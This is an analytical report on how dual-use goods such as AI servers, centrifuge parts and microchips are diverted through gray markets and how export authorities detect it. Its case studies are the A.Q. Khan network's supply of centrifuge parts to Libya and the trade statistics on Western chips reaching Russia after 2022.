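# Tracking dual-use hardware through gray-market and informal trade

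## Dual-use goods, gray markets and the ways their trade is watched

Dual-use hardware is equipment sold for civilian use that also has military, weapons or surveillance uses. Examples include machine tools, microchips, drone motors and AI servers. Governments that want to keep such goods from particular countries or buyers require a licence for some exports. But much of the trade runs through ordinary distributors, freight firms and second-hand dealers, and officials have often learned of shipments only after large quantities had arrived.

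A jig grinder, a machine that cuts extremely precise holes in metal, shows why dual-use goods are hard to control. In *Chasing the Smugglers*, Kellerman describes an American model whose spindle turns 60,000 times a minute and which is accurate to better than a thousandth of a millimetre. One owner might use it to make moulds for credit cards, another to make parts for a nuclear weapon. Controls therefore have to depend on who owns the machine and what they do with it, which inspectors can't tell by looking at the crate.

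The US legal definition of dual-use items comes from *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary to the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most dual-use export rules. Its glossary describes dual-use items as having "both commercial and military or proliferation applications", where proliferation means the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. It also says that the regulations cover purely commercial items, which matters because weapons makers buy many ordinary products. De Salazar (2024), in *Illicit technology transfers to countries of concern*, points out that many of the components at issue are on no control list and are found in small household appliances.

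### How an export control works

An export control is a law requiring a government licence before certain goods go to certain countries, buyers or uses. The United States uses the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods into ten categories, including electronics and computers, and gives each entry a code. The exporter finds the product's code, checks whether it needs a licence for the destination country, and applies for one if it does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

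A list of goods cannot cover every possible use, so many countries add a catch-all clause. It lets officials control an unlisted product when the buyer, the destination or a new potential use suggests a link to weapons. De Salazar notes that frequent use of these clauses is controversial because they affect trade that companies had good reason to think was unrestricted.

Other rules apply to the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) sets out the Entity List, whose members cannot receive specified goods without a licence, and the Unverified List, which holds companies that officials tried and failed to confirm were acting in good faith. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes one batch of 46 additions to the Entity List, two of them in Malaysia. BIS's reasons for the additions included diverting American goods to Russia and misleading officials about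 imports during inspections. BIS required a licence to send these buyers anything its regulations cover, and told applicants to expect a refusal in most cases.

The seller usually learns who the buyer is from an end-user statement or certificate. This document names the final recipient, the address and the intended use, and includes the recipient's promise not to pass the goods on. People forge these certificates, and even when one looks genuine, the recipient's promise can be false.

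The United States claims authority over controlled items even after they leave the country. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes three kinds of transaction that US law covers. An export moves a controlled item out of the United States, a re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer moves it to a new user or use without crossing a border. A Malaysian company that wants to send a controlled American server to China therefore needs US permission, "in theory at least" (Grunewald and Aird, 2023). Whether the United States can punish a company that doesn't get permission depends on whether the company has a presence in the United States, whether an extradition treaty exists and whether the local government will help.

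### One server, four routes

The American rules for selling a server containing Nvidia AI chips to a firm in Malaysia have changed over time. Quartz (2026) reported official guidance that, since November 2023, the seller has needed a licence if the firm or its parent is headquartered in China. For sales to other Malaysian firms, the seller in practice needed none. A worldwide licence rule of January 2025 would have changed that, but the government never enforced it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records its formal repeal. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced AI hardware bound for Malaysia and four other countries has needed a licence unless the recipient qualifies as US-headquartered.

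Licensed trade is lawful and supervised. BIS knows the firm, the address and the declared use before the server leaves, and an official can later visit the address and look for the server.

Now suppose the same sale took place in 2024 and the firm had Malaysian owners. After the seller shipped the server and filed an export declaration, no authority had a routine reason to check on it. This trade was lawful but unsupervised. The firm may have run the server in Kuala Lumpur ever since, or parted with it after a month, and officials in Washington would not be able to tell which.

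If the firm did sell the server to a local dealer who sells to anyone with money, the server entered the gray market, which is open or semi-open resale outside the maker's authorised channels. A resale to another Malaysian-owned company may violate only the maker's terms. If a trader instead flies the server to Shenzhen and sells it there, the flight is an unlicensed re-export under US law, but the sale may be legal in China. The flight is also legal under the law of the country of departure if that country has no control of its own on the item. De Salazar calls this situation a "grey zone" and reports that fewer than 40 states are willing to apply the export restrictions that Western governments have adopted, while nearly 150 others officially enforce only those of the UN Security Council.

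Diversion is the movement of a good from its declared buyer, place or use to one that the licence or the law does not allow. The trader's flight to Shenzhen already counts as diversion under US law. Diversion becomes a criminal scheme when people plan it and lie to carry it out. In such a scheme, the Malaysian firm is a front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. It signs a statement that the server will remain in Malaysia, then sends the server to China the following week. Grunewald and Aird distinguish fronts from shell companies, which do no real business. A front might run a genuine cloud-computing service as cover, which would let it place bulk orders directly with Nvidia or a server maker. A shell would more plausibly buy a few chips at a time from distributors.

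An inspector who finds an empty rack in Kuala Lumpur cannot tell from the rack whether a dealer bought the machine as surplus or a front company acquired it as part of a plan. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the people involved knew and what they signed.

### Five places to look

Anyone trying to track such a server can draw on sales records kept by the seller and banks, customs data, visits to the buyer's premises, goods that officials later recover or examine, and information from insiders and intelligence agencies.

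The earliest records are those of the sale. The seller's records show who ordered, how many units, where the shipment went and who paid. According to Grunewald and Aird, Nvidia and the large server makers vet their direct customers more strictly than distributors vet small buyers. Companies also have some incentive to report suspicious orders, since a voluntary report counts in their favour if a violation comes to light. But the seller profits from the order, and its records generally stop at the first buyer. The records can also mislead when the first buyer really is the end user. De Salazar describes end users who take equipment apart and copy it for a client the exporter never hears of.

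Banks hold the payment records for a sale. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit and the Commerce Department have asked them to watch for customers who overpay or ship by unusual routes. Kellerman doubts that this will yield much, and illustrates why with a fictional but recognisable mid-sized bank. The bank's software cannot read blurry scans of trade documents and relies on an outdated list of dual-use goods. It also raises so many false alarms that the staff fall behind.

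Customs data cover far more shipments than inspectors could visit, so they are the best of the five sources for estimating the size of a flow. Analysts can also compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports, a method known as mirror statistics. But shippers choose which destination to declare, and de Salazar finds that descriptions of the goods are often general or wrong. Goods that smugglers hide from customs do not appear in the data.

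People also have to review the data. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined the controls on Russia and Belarus, found that BIS specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked the results in spreadsheets. A senior BIS official compared the work to finding a needle in a haystack. One specialist looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years.

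An end-use check is a visit by officials or the seller to confirm that goods are at the location and with the party named in the paperwork. For a BIS check, a specialist in the United States picks a shipment and notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer then visits, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company. Of 676 checks concerning Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 were rated favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

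A favorable rating is good evidence about the day of the visit but weak evidence about the following month, and advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Visits are also rare. BIS completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after the goods had shipped. For China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks against 1,786,369 exports in fiscal year 2024, or roughly one for every 10,300. That ratio probably makes coverage look worse than it is, because the total appears to include harmless goods that nobody would want to inspect. The audit's findings on unfinished checks are harder to excuse. Of 642 checks selected over five years, 99 were still open in the bureau's files, including 23 that officers had never carried out, and BIS managers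 learned this from the auditors.

Staffing explains part of it. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird counted nine BIS officers posted abroad for this work, and the one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the bureau has no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

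Goods that officials recover or examine later give the firmest evidence that a particular item moved. Officials may stop a crate at a border (BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025), or technicians may open a captured weapon and read the markings on its chips. A chip from a weapon shows that at least one such part arrived, but not by what route or how many others came with it. Even the maker's name can mislead; de Salazar notes that investigators have found counterfeit components in Russian and Iranian weapons. This evidence also comes late, because someone has to buy the part, ship it and build it into a weapon before anyone can recover it.

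Insiders and intelligence can reveal who the hidden buyer is and what the intermediaries knew, which no form records. An employee may report a colleague, or an agency may intercept a message. Grunewald and Aird got the impression from talking to experts that BIS relies partly on tips from industry, while investigations by Homeland Security Investigations and by the State and Justice Departments more often begin with intelligence. This evidence tends to be detailed but narrow, because a source inside one scheme knows little about others. An agency may also prefer losing a case to exposing its source in court.

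### Flow, lag and stock

The detection lag is the time from the first diverted shipment until an authority or the public learns of the flow. Simple arithmetic, using only invented numbers, illustrates how fast goods accumulate during that time.

Suppose 500 chips a month reach a buyer who should not have them, and nobody notices for 18 months. The buyer then holds 500 × 18 = 9,000 chips. Suppose instead that the flow starts at 500 in the first month and doubles every six months. Each month's shipment is then 2^(1/6), or about 1.122, times the one before, and the total after *L* months is

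500 × (2^(*L*/6) − 1) / (2^(1/6) − 1).

After 18 months the top bracket is 2³ − 1 = 7, and the total comes to about 28,600.

| Months since first shipment | Stock at a steady 500 a month | Stock if the monthly flow doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 12,200 |
| 18 | 9,000 | 28,600 |
| 24 | 12,000 | 61,200 |

In the growing case, more than half of the 28,600 chips arrive in the last six months. Detection at month 12 instead of month 18 would have left the buyer with well under half of them. An official who estimated the size of the problem from the first few shipments would have guessed far too low.

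How much a buyer's existing stock matters depends on the goods. Missiles use up their chips when fired, so the buyer has to keep buying, and a late crackdown can still hurt. A late crackdown has less effect on servers because they keep working for years after the last shipment.

### Detecting, proving, disclosing, stopping

Officials have detected a flow when they have good reason to think it exists. They have proved it when their evidence will satisfy a court or an agency, and disclosed it when they have told the public, including other sellers. The flow has stopped only when the goods no longer arrive. These four events can happen in almost any order.

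Authorities in Riga intercepted a jig grinder from Connecticut well before prosecutors proved a case in court. US prosecutors alleged a plan to export the machine to Latvia and re-export it from there to Russia. In June 2022, Latvian and Estonian police arrested three people at the Justice Department's request. According to the BIS annual report, one defendant, Stanislav Romanyuk, was sentenced in November 2024, more than two years after the arrests. He received 33 months in prison for conspiracy to launder money internationally.

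That was a single machine, but when shipments repeat, every month between detecting a flow and stopping it adds to the buyer's stock. If officials in the invented example notice the growing flow at month 18 and need another six months to shut it down, the buyer ends up with 61,200 chips instead of 28,600. Real delays can be longer. The Inspector General's Russia audit found that BIS had opened 290 cases in the period under review and closed seven, and that a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close.

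Without waiting for a verdict, BIS can put a company on the Entity List or issue a temporary denial order that bars it from handling controlled goods. A smaller step is to add the company to an internal watch list, which flags it for closer screening when it applies for a licence. BIS officials told the auditors that this should happen within days of a failed check, but BIS took 706 days to add one company and had not added 15 of the 94 companies with unverified results.

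Stopping one company may not stop the flow of goods either. Grunewald and Aird observe that uncovering a shell company's activities can take years, while setting up a new one takes days. De Salazar reports that some front companies exist for a single day, too short a time for any sanctions list to include them. Publishing a company's name also warns the smugglers. An agency that keeps the name secret can go on watching them, but an honest distributor then has no way of knowing that it should refuse their orders.

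## The Khan network's trade in centrifuge parts

Abdul Qadeer Khan directed Pakistan's nuclear programme for 25 years and later sold its technology abroad. British and American intelligence agencies had to choose between watching his network and acting against it. By April 2000 British analysts had evidence linking Khan to a supply of uranium-enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. The agencies put off closing the network until 2003, when they diverted a ship with centrifuge parts aboard to an Italian port.

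A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotope useful in weapons from the rest. One machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that about 3,000 machines running for a year can produce enough material for one bomb. Building that many takes an enormous number of parts, many of them rings, tubes and flanges that could also go into a pump or a drilling rig.

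### From buying to selling

Khan began as a buyer. He had worked for a company involved in building an enrichment plant in the Netherlands, and in 1976 he took Dutch and German centrifuge designs to Pakistan. He then needed the hardware, and the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes him operating under cover as a businessman in dual-use goods when export controls were loose. BASIC's *The measure of Dr Khan* summarises evidence that weak Dutch rules let dual-use nuclear components leave the Netherlands over 30 years.

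Some of Khan's suppliers probably knew what the goods were for. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) distinguishes European middlemen who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s from firms that did not know the parts' purpose, because the parts resembled those used in oil drilling or water treatment. Much of the police account relies on statements by B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who got to know Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Malaysia later arrested Tahir under a law that allows detention without trial, so his claims are best read as allegations.

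Khan eventually began selling through this buying network, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) explains. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s. Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 he sent two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges from Dubai to Iran, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Around 2000, Khan probably supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment.

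The Pakistani state's role in the Khan network's trade varied from deal to deal. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for Pakistan, while his sales to Libya were almost entirely private business.

### The Libyan order

Libya took a long time to become a serious customer. The fullest official chronology is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes to check that they are peaceful. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, and Libya declined because it lacked the skills and resources. After a second round of talks, Libya received drawings and some components in January 1991. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya the next year,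 and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya renewed contact in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older design, with parts for 200 more.

Tahir dated the first Libyan approach to 1997, and Libya's first account left out the earlier contacts. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* recounts that Libya corrected its account in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network had told inspectors a different story. The correction makes the detection lag much longer. British analysts connected Khan with a Libyan supply almost three years after the 1997 delivery, and the public learned of it after six and a half years. If the lag is counted from the components of 1991, those figures rise to about nine years and almost thirteen.

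In September 2000 Libya received two sample centrifuges of a more advanced design. It then ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems for a complete plant. Each machine had roughly 100 different components, according to an American study reported by Dawn, so the order came to about 1 million parts.

Second-hand machines from Pakistan could hardly cover an order of that size, so the network contracted the work out. The IAEA identified entities in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, South Africa and Turkey, that took part in the manufacturing and shipping. A workshop typically imported metal or subcomponents, made its part and sent it under a false end-user certificate to Dubai, where someone repackaged it for Libya.

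### An oil and gas contract in Shah Alam

One such workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a factory with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, Malaysia. According to the Royal Malaysia Police, Tahir had planned to make the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he offered SCOPE a one-off contract worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million). The staff believed they were making oil and gas components for Dubai.

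The purchases would not have alerted a licensing officer. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore, in grades that were not on any control list. Its machine tools came mostly from Britain, France and Taiwan. Between December 2002 and August 2003, it sent the finished parts in four shipments to a Dubai firm called Aryash Trading Company. The police found no document showing that SCOPE itself had exported anything to Libya. They found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to another Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but a consultant named Urs Tinner had instructed that the consignment go to a third company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, and it was sent there.

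Tahir had recommended Tinner to the factory. Staff told the police that Tinner took back his drawings whenever a component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this explanation. He left in October 2003, the month of the seizure, and allegedly took his computer's hard disc and his personnel file.

The police concluded that the managers had not known what they were making. That finding calls for caution because the prime minister's son held a stake in the company's parent (Taipei Times, 2008). The police's claim that the parts revealed little about their purpose is easier to believe. Malaysian nuclear specialists who studied photographs of the parts could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge, and thought they would fit many industrial or household devices. SCOPE's manager told the Taipei Times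 (2004) that up to 30 other Malaysian companies could have made them.

The police also argued that SCOPE had broken no law, because Malaysia's atomic energy licensing act did not cover such components. If the police were right, the components left Malaysia legally and without supervision, and a Malaysian official who had opened the crates would have had no grounds to stop the shipment.

### What was on the ship, and what was in Libya

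On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. According to one account that RUSI relates, American and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted, and US military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse. The authorities knew which containers to ask for because Western agencies had informants inside the network and had followed the goods from Malaysia.

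The wooden boxes inside had SCOPE's logo on them. The Malaysian police list totals 25,442 aluminium parts of nine kinds, or about 2.5 per cent of the million that Libya needed. That percentage probably understates the size of the shipment. The list includes 2,208 each of casings and two other components, which suggests a batch meant for about 2,200 machines, more than a fifth of the order.

Libya publicly renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003 and let inspectors in. The inspectors found that parts for the advanced centrifuges had been arriving in large quantities since December 2002, but none of the rotating parts, which a centrifuge cannot work without, had come. Libya had made more progress with the older centrifuges. One passed a test in October 2000. Technicians then began to install linked groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but none was complete when Libya moved the equipment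 for security reasons in April 2002.

Libya had also obtained about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, after exploring a purchase of 20 tonnes. Libya said it had never put nuclear material into the centrifuges, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict this. Libya had received documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon, but inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked from them.

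The programme's size surprised outside experts, and Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that he was shocked at how long it had been running. But RUSI reports that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates, and that Khan had to replace some because the quality was so poor.

### Three years of watching

British analysts knew much of this while it was happening. The table compares the conclusions of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, with what Libya was receiving at the time.

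| Period | What Libya received | What the committee had concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | 20 older centrifuges and parts for 200 more | Only intermittent clues that Khan was discussing sales |
| 2000 | Two advanced centrifuges and the first uranium hexafluoride | April: enrichment equipment was going to a customer thought to be Libya. September: the network was expanding to mass-produce parts |
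| 2001 to mid-2002 | More uranium hexafluoride, a machine workshop and weapon design documents | March 2002: Khan was working through Dubai and had production in Malaysia. July 2002: his network was central to the whole Libyan programme |
| From December 2002 | Parts for advanced centrifuges, in bulk | January 2003: Libya's progress was becoming a particular concern |

The committee therefore knew about the Malaysian production nine months before the first of SCOPE's four shipments to Aryash. The containers at Taranto came from the fourth shipment.

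Defenders of the delay can point out that Khan did not depend on any one factory. If the agencies had closed SCOPE in 2002, he could have taken the drawings to another company able to do the work, and everyone in the network would have known that somebody was watching. The agencies wanted to learn how far the network extended and what it was supplying to other countries. While they waited, they identified more of the people in the supply chain, as well as the shipping companies and some of the banks.

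When Britain and the United States did act, RUSI argues, the seizure gave them physical proof that they could use in diplomacy without revealing some of their sources. They confronted Libyan officials with the evidence while Libya was still deciding how much to admit. When inspectors arrived, Libyan officials tried to hide parts of the programme but failed because the two governments already knew so much about it. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

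Libya nevertheless kept receiving equipment throughout. Dawn reported that a British customs investigator, Atif Amin, found evidence in 2000 that the network was supplying Libya, and that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, pulled him off the case. The weapon documents reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, more than a year after the committee's first warnings. Documents are harder to contain than aluminium parts, which officials can confiscate, because a file may already have been copied. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form.

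The seizure may not have stopped the deliveries. Tahir claimed that the BBC China also carried castings and dynamos from a Turkish supplier, and that nobody seized them. Two weeks later, by his account, he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai, and those arrived too.

This strategy turned out to be less risky with Libya because Libya could make so little use of what it bought. The agencies could not have relied on that in 2000. A more capable buyer might have built a working plant from three years of deliveries. Iran and North Korea both went on to build large centrifuge programmes, although experts still disagree about how much Khan contributed to them. The gap between official suspicion and public action over Megaspeed, a large AI-chip customer under investigation, poses a harder version of the same problem, because a server works as soon as someone plugs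 it in.

The decision to wait only partly explains the network's success. Khan had been trading for more than two decades by then. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, are most disturbed by how poorly the non-proliferation system did at exposing him in that time.

### Resolution 1540 and the refused enquiry

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to control the export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of related goods. These requirements cover both gaps that had let the Libyan order through: the manufacturing country did not control the parts, and traders at a port could change the paperwork and send the goods on.

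Governments have been slow to meet these duties. In *Unfair Trade*, Tarvainen (2009), then head of the IAEA's nuclear trade analysis unit, wrote that information from the resolution's first years showed that some national controls were too weak to police the trade. He added that governments might not know what was happening in free-trade zones on their own territory. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, did create export controls. Speakers at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event attributed this to American pressure, as the country had faced the prospect of needing a licence for many more of its purchases from the United States.

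The IAEA also changed its methods. Its inspectors had traditionally concentrated on nuclear facilities and government declarations. According to Tarvainen, they had picked up weak signs in Libya but did not know whether these mattered, even though some governments had been following the programme for some time. The agency set up his unit in November 2004 to study procurement networks. In 2006 it began asking governments and companies for information about trade, including enquiries that companies had turned down.

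Refused enquiries are useful because they reveal attempted purchases that don't appear in customs records or trade statistics, since nothing ships. The buyer still needs the part and will probably ask another manufacturer. Each manufacturer sees only one strange request, but someone who collects the requests from several countries may recognise the same buyer behind them, or notice that the items together make up a centrifuge plant. In the best case, the warning comes before the first shipment.

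The method fails when a company notices nothing suspicious. If the police were right about SCOPE, it accepted its order in good faith and would have had no suspicion to report. The method also depends on voluntary reports. By the end of 2007 the IAEA had contacted some 20 states, and several were sharing information about refused enquiries and denied export licences. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 exporting countries, already told one another about such denials, but in 2009 the agency did not regularly receive that information. Its staff had proposed that the governing board ask all member states for data on enquiries, denials and exports, but the committee that considered this could not agree on any recommendation.

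There is little public evidence of what the programme has achieved. Tarvainen names no hidden programme that a refused enquiry exposed, and he saw no sign that covert nuclear trade was falling. The IAEA promises confidentiality to participating states, so a success might never become public. But the work continued. The agency listed a project on early detection through trade indicators in its plans for 2012 and 2013, and the UK government was still helping it improve its analysis of trade data between 2016 and 2021.

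## Western microchips in Russian weapons after 2022

The evidence on Russia's purchases of Western chips comes mostly from customs records, whereas informants supplied much of the evidence against Khan's network. This is because Russia buys far more than the network did, largely through ordinary electronics dealers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several other governments restricted exports of chips and other goods that Russian arms makers need. Researchers call this group the sanctions coalition. Russian imports of the most important items fell by almost half, then recovered within about six months, mostly through sellers in China and Hong Kong. How much the controls have achieved since then is still disputed, partly because Russia no longer publishes the records needed to settle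 the question.

### A watch list of tariff codes

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonised System, whose six-digit codes mean the same thing in almost every country. Code 854231, for example, covers processors and controllers. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) contains 50 such codes for goods involved in weapons that Russia has used against Ukraine, including the Kalibr cruise missile and the Orlan-10 drone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the same list, which it drew up with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom.

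Tier 1 of the list covers integrated circuits, which Russia barely produces and only a few companies elsewhere can supply. Tier 2 covers electronics for wireless communication and satellite navigation. Tier 3 covers other electronic parts, bearings and optics, and Tier 4 covers computer-controlled machine tools and the equipment for making and testing circuit boards. Officials and companies use the list to decide what to watch first, but the EU restricts far more than its 50 codes. Lefebvre (2026) counts more than 2,100 restricted products by December 2025, around 800 of them dual-use, in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*.

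Older control lists define products by technical performance, which customs data do not record. Tariff codes let anyone with trade statistics add up the trade in listed goods. But the codes are broad. A processor for a missile and one for a cash register can share a code, so a total for the 50 codes includes many goods that weapons makers never use.

### What the Russian import records contained

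*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses records of individual Russian imports and an earlier version of the list, with 45 codes. The study came from the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute (KSE Institute) and a working group that consults with the Ukrainian government, which wants stricter controls.

For each shipment, researchers tried to identify the company responsible for the product, the country where it was made, the firm that sold it to Russia, the last country it was shipped from, and the Russian buyer. These can all be in different places. An American company's chip might be made in Malaysia, sold by a dealer in Hong Kong and flown to Moscow from Shenzhen. Statistics on American exports to Russia would not include it.

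The table gives shares of Russia's high-priority imports by value in January to October 2023.

| Stage | Coalition countries | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's headquarters | 43.9% | 41.0% | not given separately |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | not given separately |
| Final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% |
| Place of final dispatch | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% |

Coalition companies were responsible for nearly half of the goods, but coalition customs officers could see only about one-twentieth of them leaving directly for Russia. Some never entered a coalition country, because factories elsewhere, mostly in China, made about $2 billion worth for coalition companies. Intel's products accounted for $351 million of the imports and those of Analog Devices, another American chipmaker, for $269 million. These figures do not show that either company broke the law, because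 distributors can resell chips without the maker's knowledge and some sales qualified for exemptions. There were also many sellers, and the largest, a Hong Kong company, supplied $159 million, or less than 2 per cent of the total.

Before the controls, from January 2021 to February 2022, Russia imported an average of $1.04 billion of these goods a month. The average fell to $565 million between March and July 2022, returned to $1.04 billion between August and December, and was $932 million in the first ten months of 2023, which Bilousova and colleagues put at 10 per cent below the pre-war level. However, their total for those ten months is $8.77 billion, or $877 million a month, which would be a fall of about 16 per cent.

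The choice of baseline matters more than that discrepancy. Russian buyers stocked up in the last quarter of 2021, when imports averaged $1.59 billion a month. Without those three months, the pre-war average is about $890 million a month, and against that baseline imports in 2023 had hardly fallen.

### Mirror statistics: the EU and Kyrgyzstan

Mirror statistics rely on two governments recording the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made the method well known in 2004 with a study of "missing imports" in China. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. The gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes, which suggested that importers were undervaluing or mislabelling goods to avoid the taxes.

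The same comparison works for European electronics going to Kyrgyzstan. An analyst compares the EU's export records for the high-priority codes with Kyrgyzstan's import records for the same codes and months. The Kyrgyz total should be slightly higher, because import values normally include freight and insurance while export values do not. Suppose the EU recorded €10 million of exports. A Kyrgyz figure of €10.5 million would suggest that everything arrived. A figure of €6 million would mean that about €4 million of goods left Europe but never reached Kyrgyz customs. Overland routes to Kyrgyzstan can cross Russia, so somebody may have unloaded them there.

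Trade records can match even when the goods end up in Russia, since a dealer in Bishkek can receive them properly and then send them on. Analysts therefore also need to estimate how much Kyrgyzstan would have imported without the war. The simplest estimate is the pre-war level. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of high-priority goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800 per cent higher than before the war, or nearly nine times the pre-war level. By this estimate, about 89 per cent of those imports were above the expected level.

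Kyrgyzstan's exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose by 1,200 per cent over the same period. The two percentages start from different amounts, which the regulation does not give, so they cannot show whether Kyrgyzstan sent on more than it received. A thirteenfold rise from a very small base can still be a small trade. Russia has stopped publishing its import statistics, so no one can check the Kyrgyz export figure against them.

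Several innocent explanations could account for a jump in Kyrgyz imports:

- The Kyrgyz economy may have grown, in which case imports of unrestricted goods should have risen by a similar proportion.
- Prices may have gone up, which the analyst can check by counting items or kilograms instead of euros.
- Kyrgyz firms that used to buy European equipment from distributors in Moscow may now buy it directly. If so, Kyrgyz imports of that equipment from Russia should have fallen by about as much.
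- One large project, such as a new mobile network, may have needed a lot of equipment. Imports should then drop back when the project ends, and the equipment should stay in the country.

None of these would make Kyrgyz exports of the same kinds of goods to Russia rise at the same time. A rise in both Kyrgyz imports and exports to Russia is stronger evidence of rerouting than either alone, although it doesn't identify a particular router that made both journeys.

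### Separating rerouting from ordinary growth

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, built these checks into a statistical test. They used monthly exports by product from January 2017 to December 2022 and looked at Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia and Belarus, so goods can cross into Russia with few border checks.

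Their method is a triple difference. Let *g* stand for the growth in EU and UK exports after March 2022, *S* for sanctioned goods, *O* for other goods, *K* for the three countries and *W* for the rest of the world. In simplified form, the quantity of interest is

[*g*(*S*, *K*) − *g*(*O*, *K*)] − [*g*(*S*, *W*) − *g*(*O*, *W*)].

The first bracket removes the effect of an economic boom in Kazakhstan, because a boom would raise imports of both kinds of goods. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of a worldwide rise in demand for sanctioned goods. If nobody was rerouting trade, the result should be close to zero.

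Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 30 per cent relative to other goods. Before March 2022, exports of both groups of goods had followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the difference. The test can't rule out another change that affected only sanctioned goods in those three countries, such as Kazakh firms ceasing to buy them through Moscow. But the three countries' own exports to Russia also rose most for sanctioned goods.

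The extra exports to the three countries equalled only about 10 per cent of Russia's lost direct trade in sanctioned goods, but the share was rising and was much higher for more than 200 products. Chupilkin and colleagues also found patterns consistent with goods disappearing in transit through Russia, and weaker signs that exporters were using false product codes.

### Hong Kong, China and the routes that statistics hide

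Russia bought far more common high-priority (CHP) goods elsewhere than from Central Asia, which attracts attention because a large increase is easy to see in a small economy. In the 2023 import records, sellers in the Eurasian Economic Union accounted for 2 per cent of these goods, against 6.9 per cent for Turkey and 30.9 per cent for Hong Kong. The 2 per cent is too low because the records leave out some trade within the customs union. Even so, in the KSE Institute's quarterly *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) see little evidence that coalition countries rerouted these exports through the union on a large scale. The main exception is network equipment, which Sweden, the United States and Latvia sold to the region in much larger amounts.

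Mirror statistics are much less useful for Hong Kong, Turkey and mainland China. All three buy so many of these goods from the coalition for their own use or for lawful resale that the portion going on to Russia is hard to detect in the total. The method works best on small routes, so it can make those routes look more important than they are.

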